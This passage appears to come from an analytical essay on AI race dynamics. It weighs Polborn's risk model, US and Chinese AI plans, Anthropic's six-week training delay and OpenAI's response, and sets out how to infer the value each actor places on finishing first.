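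The formula also overstates how much extra players reduce the risk, because it accounts only for small changes. With more than two players, a player can gain from a big jump past all the others even when a small step wouldn't help. The table accounts for such jumps. In Polborn's example with *k* = 30 and *w* = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 42 percent for two players and 21 percent for ten, but with ten players, big jumps stop being worthwhile only at a risk of about 34 percent.

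He also assumes that ten systems with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than one, because a single unknown limit applies to all of them. If each system carried its own risk, the combined risk would be 57 percent for ten systems at 8 percent each and 26 percent for two at 14 percent each. The finding therefore fits dangers from the technology better than dangers from individual companies' mistakes. It is bad news for the United States and China, because risk in his model is highest with two competitors.

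### What governments say the prize is

Official plans contain both views of AI. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", links leadership in AI to economic and military power. It also identifies slow adoption by large organizations as a main obstacle and calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. A month later, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

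The Chinese targets seem to apply Ding's theory, but a government can want wide adoption and also place a high value on finishing first. The American export program could even raise the priority share, because if early exporters can make other countries depend on their systems, part of the gain from adoption goes to those who export first.

At least some American officials seem to care about being first in AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose to China. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude in certain offensive operations, according to a Politico report summarized in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. That dispute was about how the military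 could use existing systems, so it shows that the Pentagon values AI but not how much it values having it first.

The military part of the prize may be smaller than leaders think. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, partly because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. In Polborn's model, one government that overestimates the prize is enough to set the level of danger for both.

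### What laboratory leaders say, and what they do

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That implies a high national priority share, contrary to Ding's view. His separate reason for wanting Anthropic itself near the front is that other companies copy a leader's safety practices more readily. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field and that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is behind. thezvi cites this admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well.

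OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It endorses limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also describes competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, and says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Predicting acceleration doesn't contradict favoring limits on it, but the prediction gives competitors no reason to expect OpenAI to slow down.

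Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, is useful because a company faces legal risk if it misleads investors. TechCentral.ie notes that Anthropic warns in it that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it won't slow down beyond certain steps unless the whole industry does.

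The delay a month later seems to contradict that last point, though perhaps only slightly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Moving that many people is a real sacrifice. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. METR had also just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

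*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Anthropic released two new models on November 9, three weeks before the essay appeared. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the value of the prize.

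According to the same post, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and it wants a law that makes every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. It is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. One would expect this of a company that fears falling behind, although a company might also ask Congress for more than it expects to get.

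### How to find out what each actor thinks winning is worth

One can infer how much a player values winning from its choice between speed and safety, provided one knows what it expected to gain and to risk. In Polborn's units, a player that accepts an extra chance *r* of disaster for an extra chance *g* of winning safely values winning at *r*/*g* or more, and one that refuses the trade values it at *r*/*g* or less.

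Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, this means *w* = 0. But Compton then set a limit of about three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and the project continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. If he thought the bomb raised the chance of victory by ten percentage points, his willingness to accept that risk implies a *w* of 0.00003, which is tiny but above zero.

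The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's delay. Suppose the company expected the six-week delay to lower its chance of a safe win by 2 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 1 point. Its *w* is then at most 0.5, and its φ at most one third. If it expected the chance of disaster to fall by 4 points, its φ could be as high as two thirds. Outsiders don't know either estimate, but the evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit with employee-like access could record both before each decision. They would learn most from the delays the company considered and rejected, because a rejected delay puts a lower limit on the prize.

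Rivals' reactions offer another test. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows down, the other two also slow down because they have less to fear from it. If OpenAI and Google keep the same pace while Anthropic waits, competition with Anthropic may not be what drives them. Or they may doubt that Anthropic has really slowed down, so this test would work best with a delay that outsiders can verify.

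The best evidence of how much a government values winning would be what it gives up to stay first. A government that accepted the diffusion view should be willing to slow its own laboratories by a few months while it still had a lead, and to let its firms use a rival's systems if those were better and safe. If it refuses both and spends far more on frontier computing than on training people to use AI, it probably places a high value on finishing first, whatever it claims in its adoption plan.
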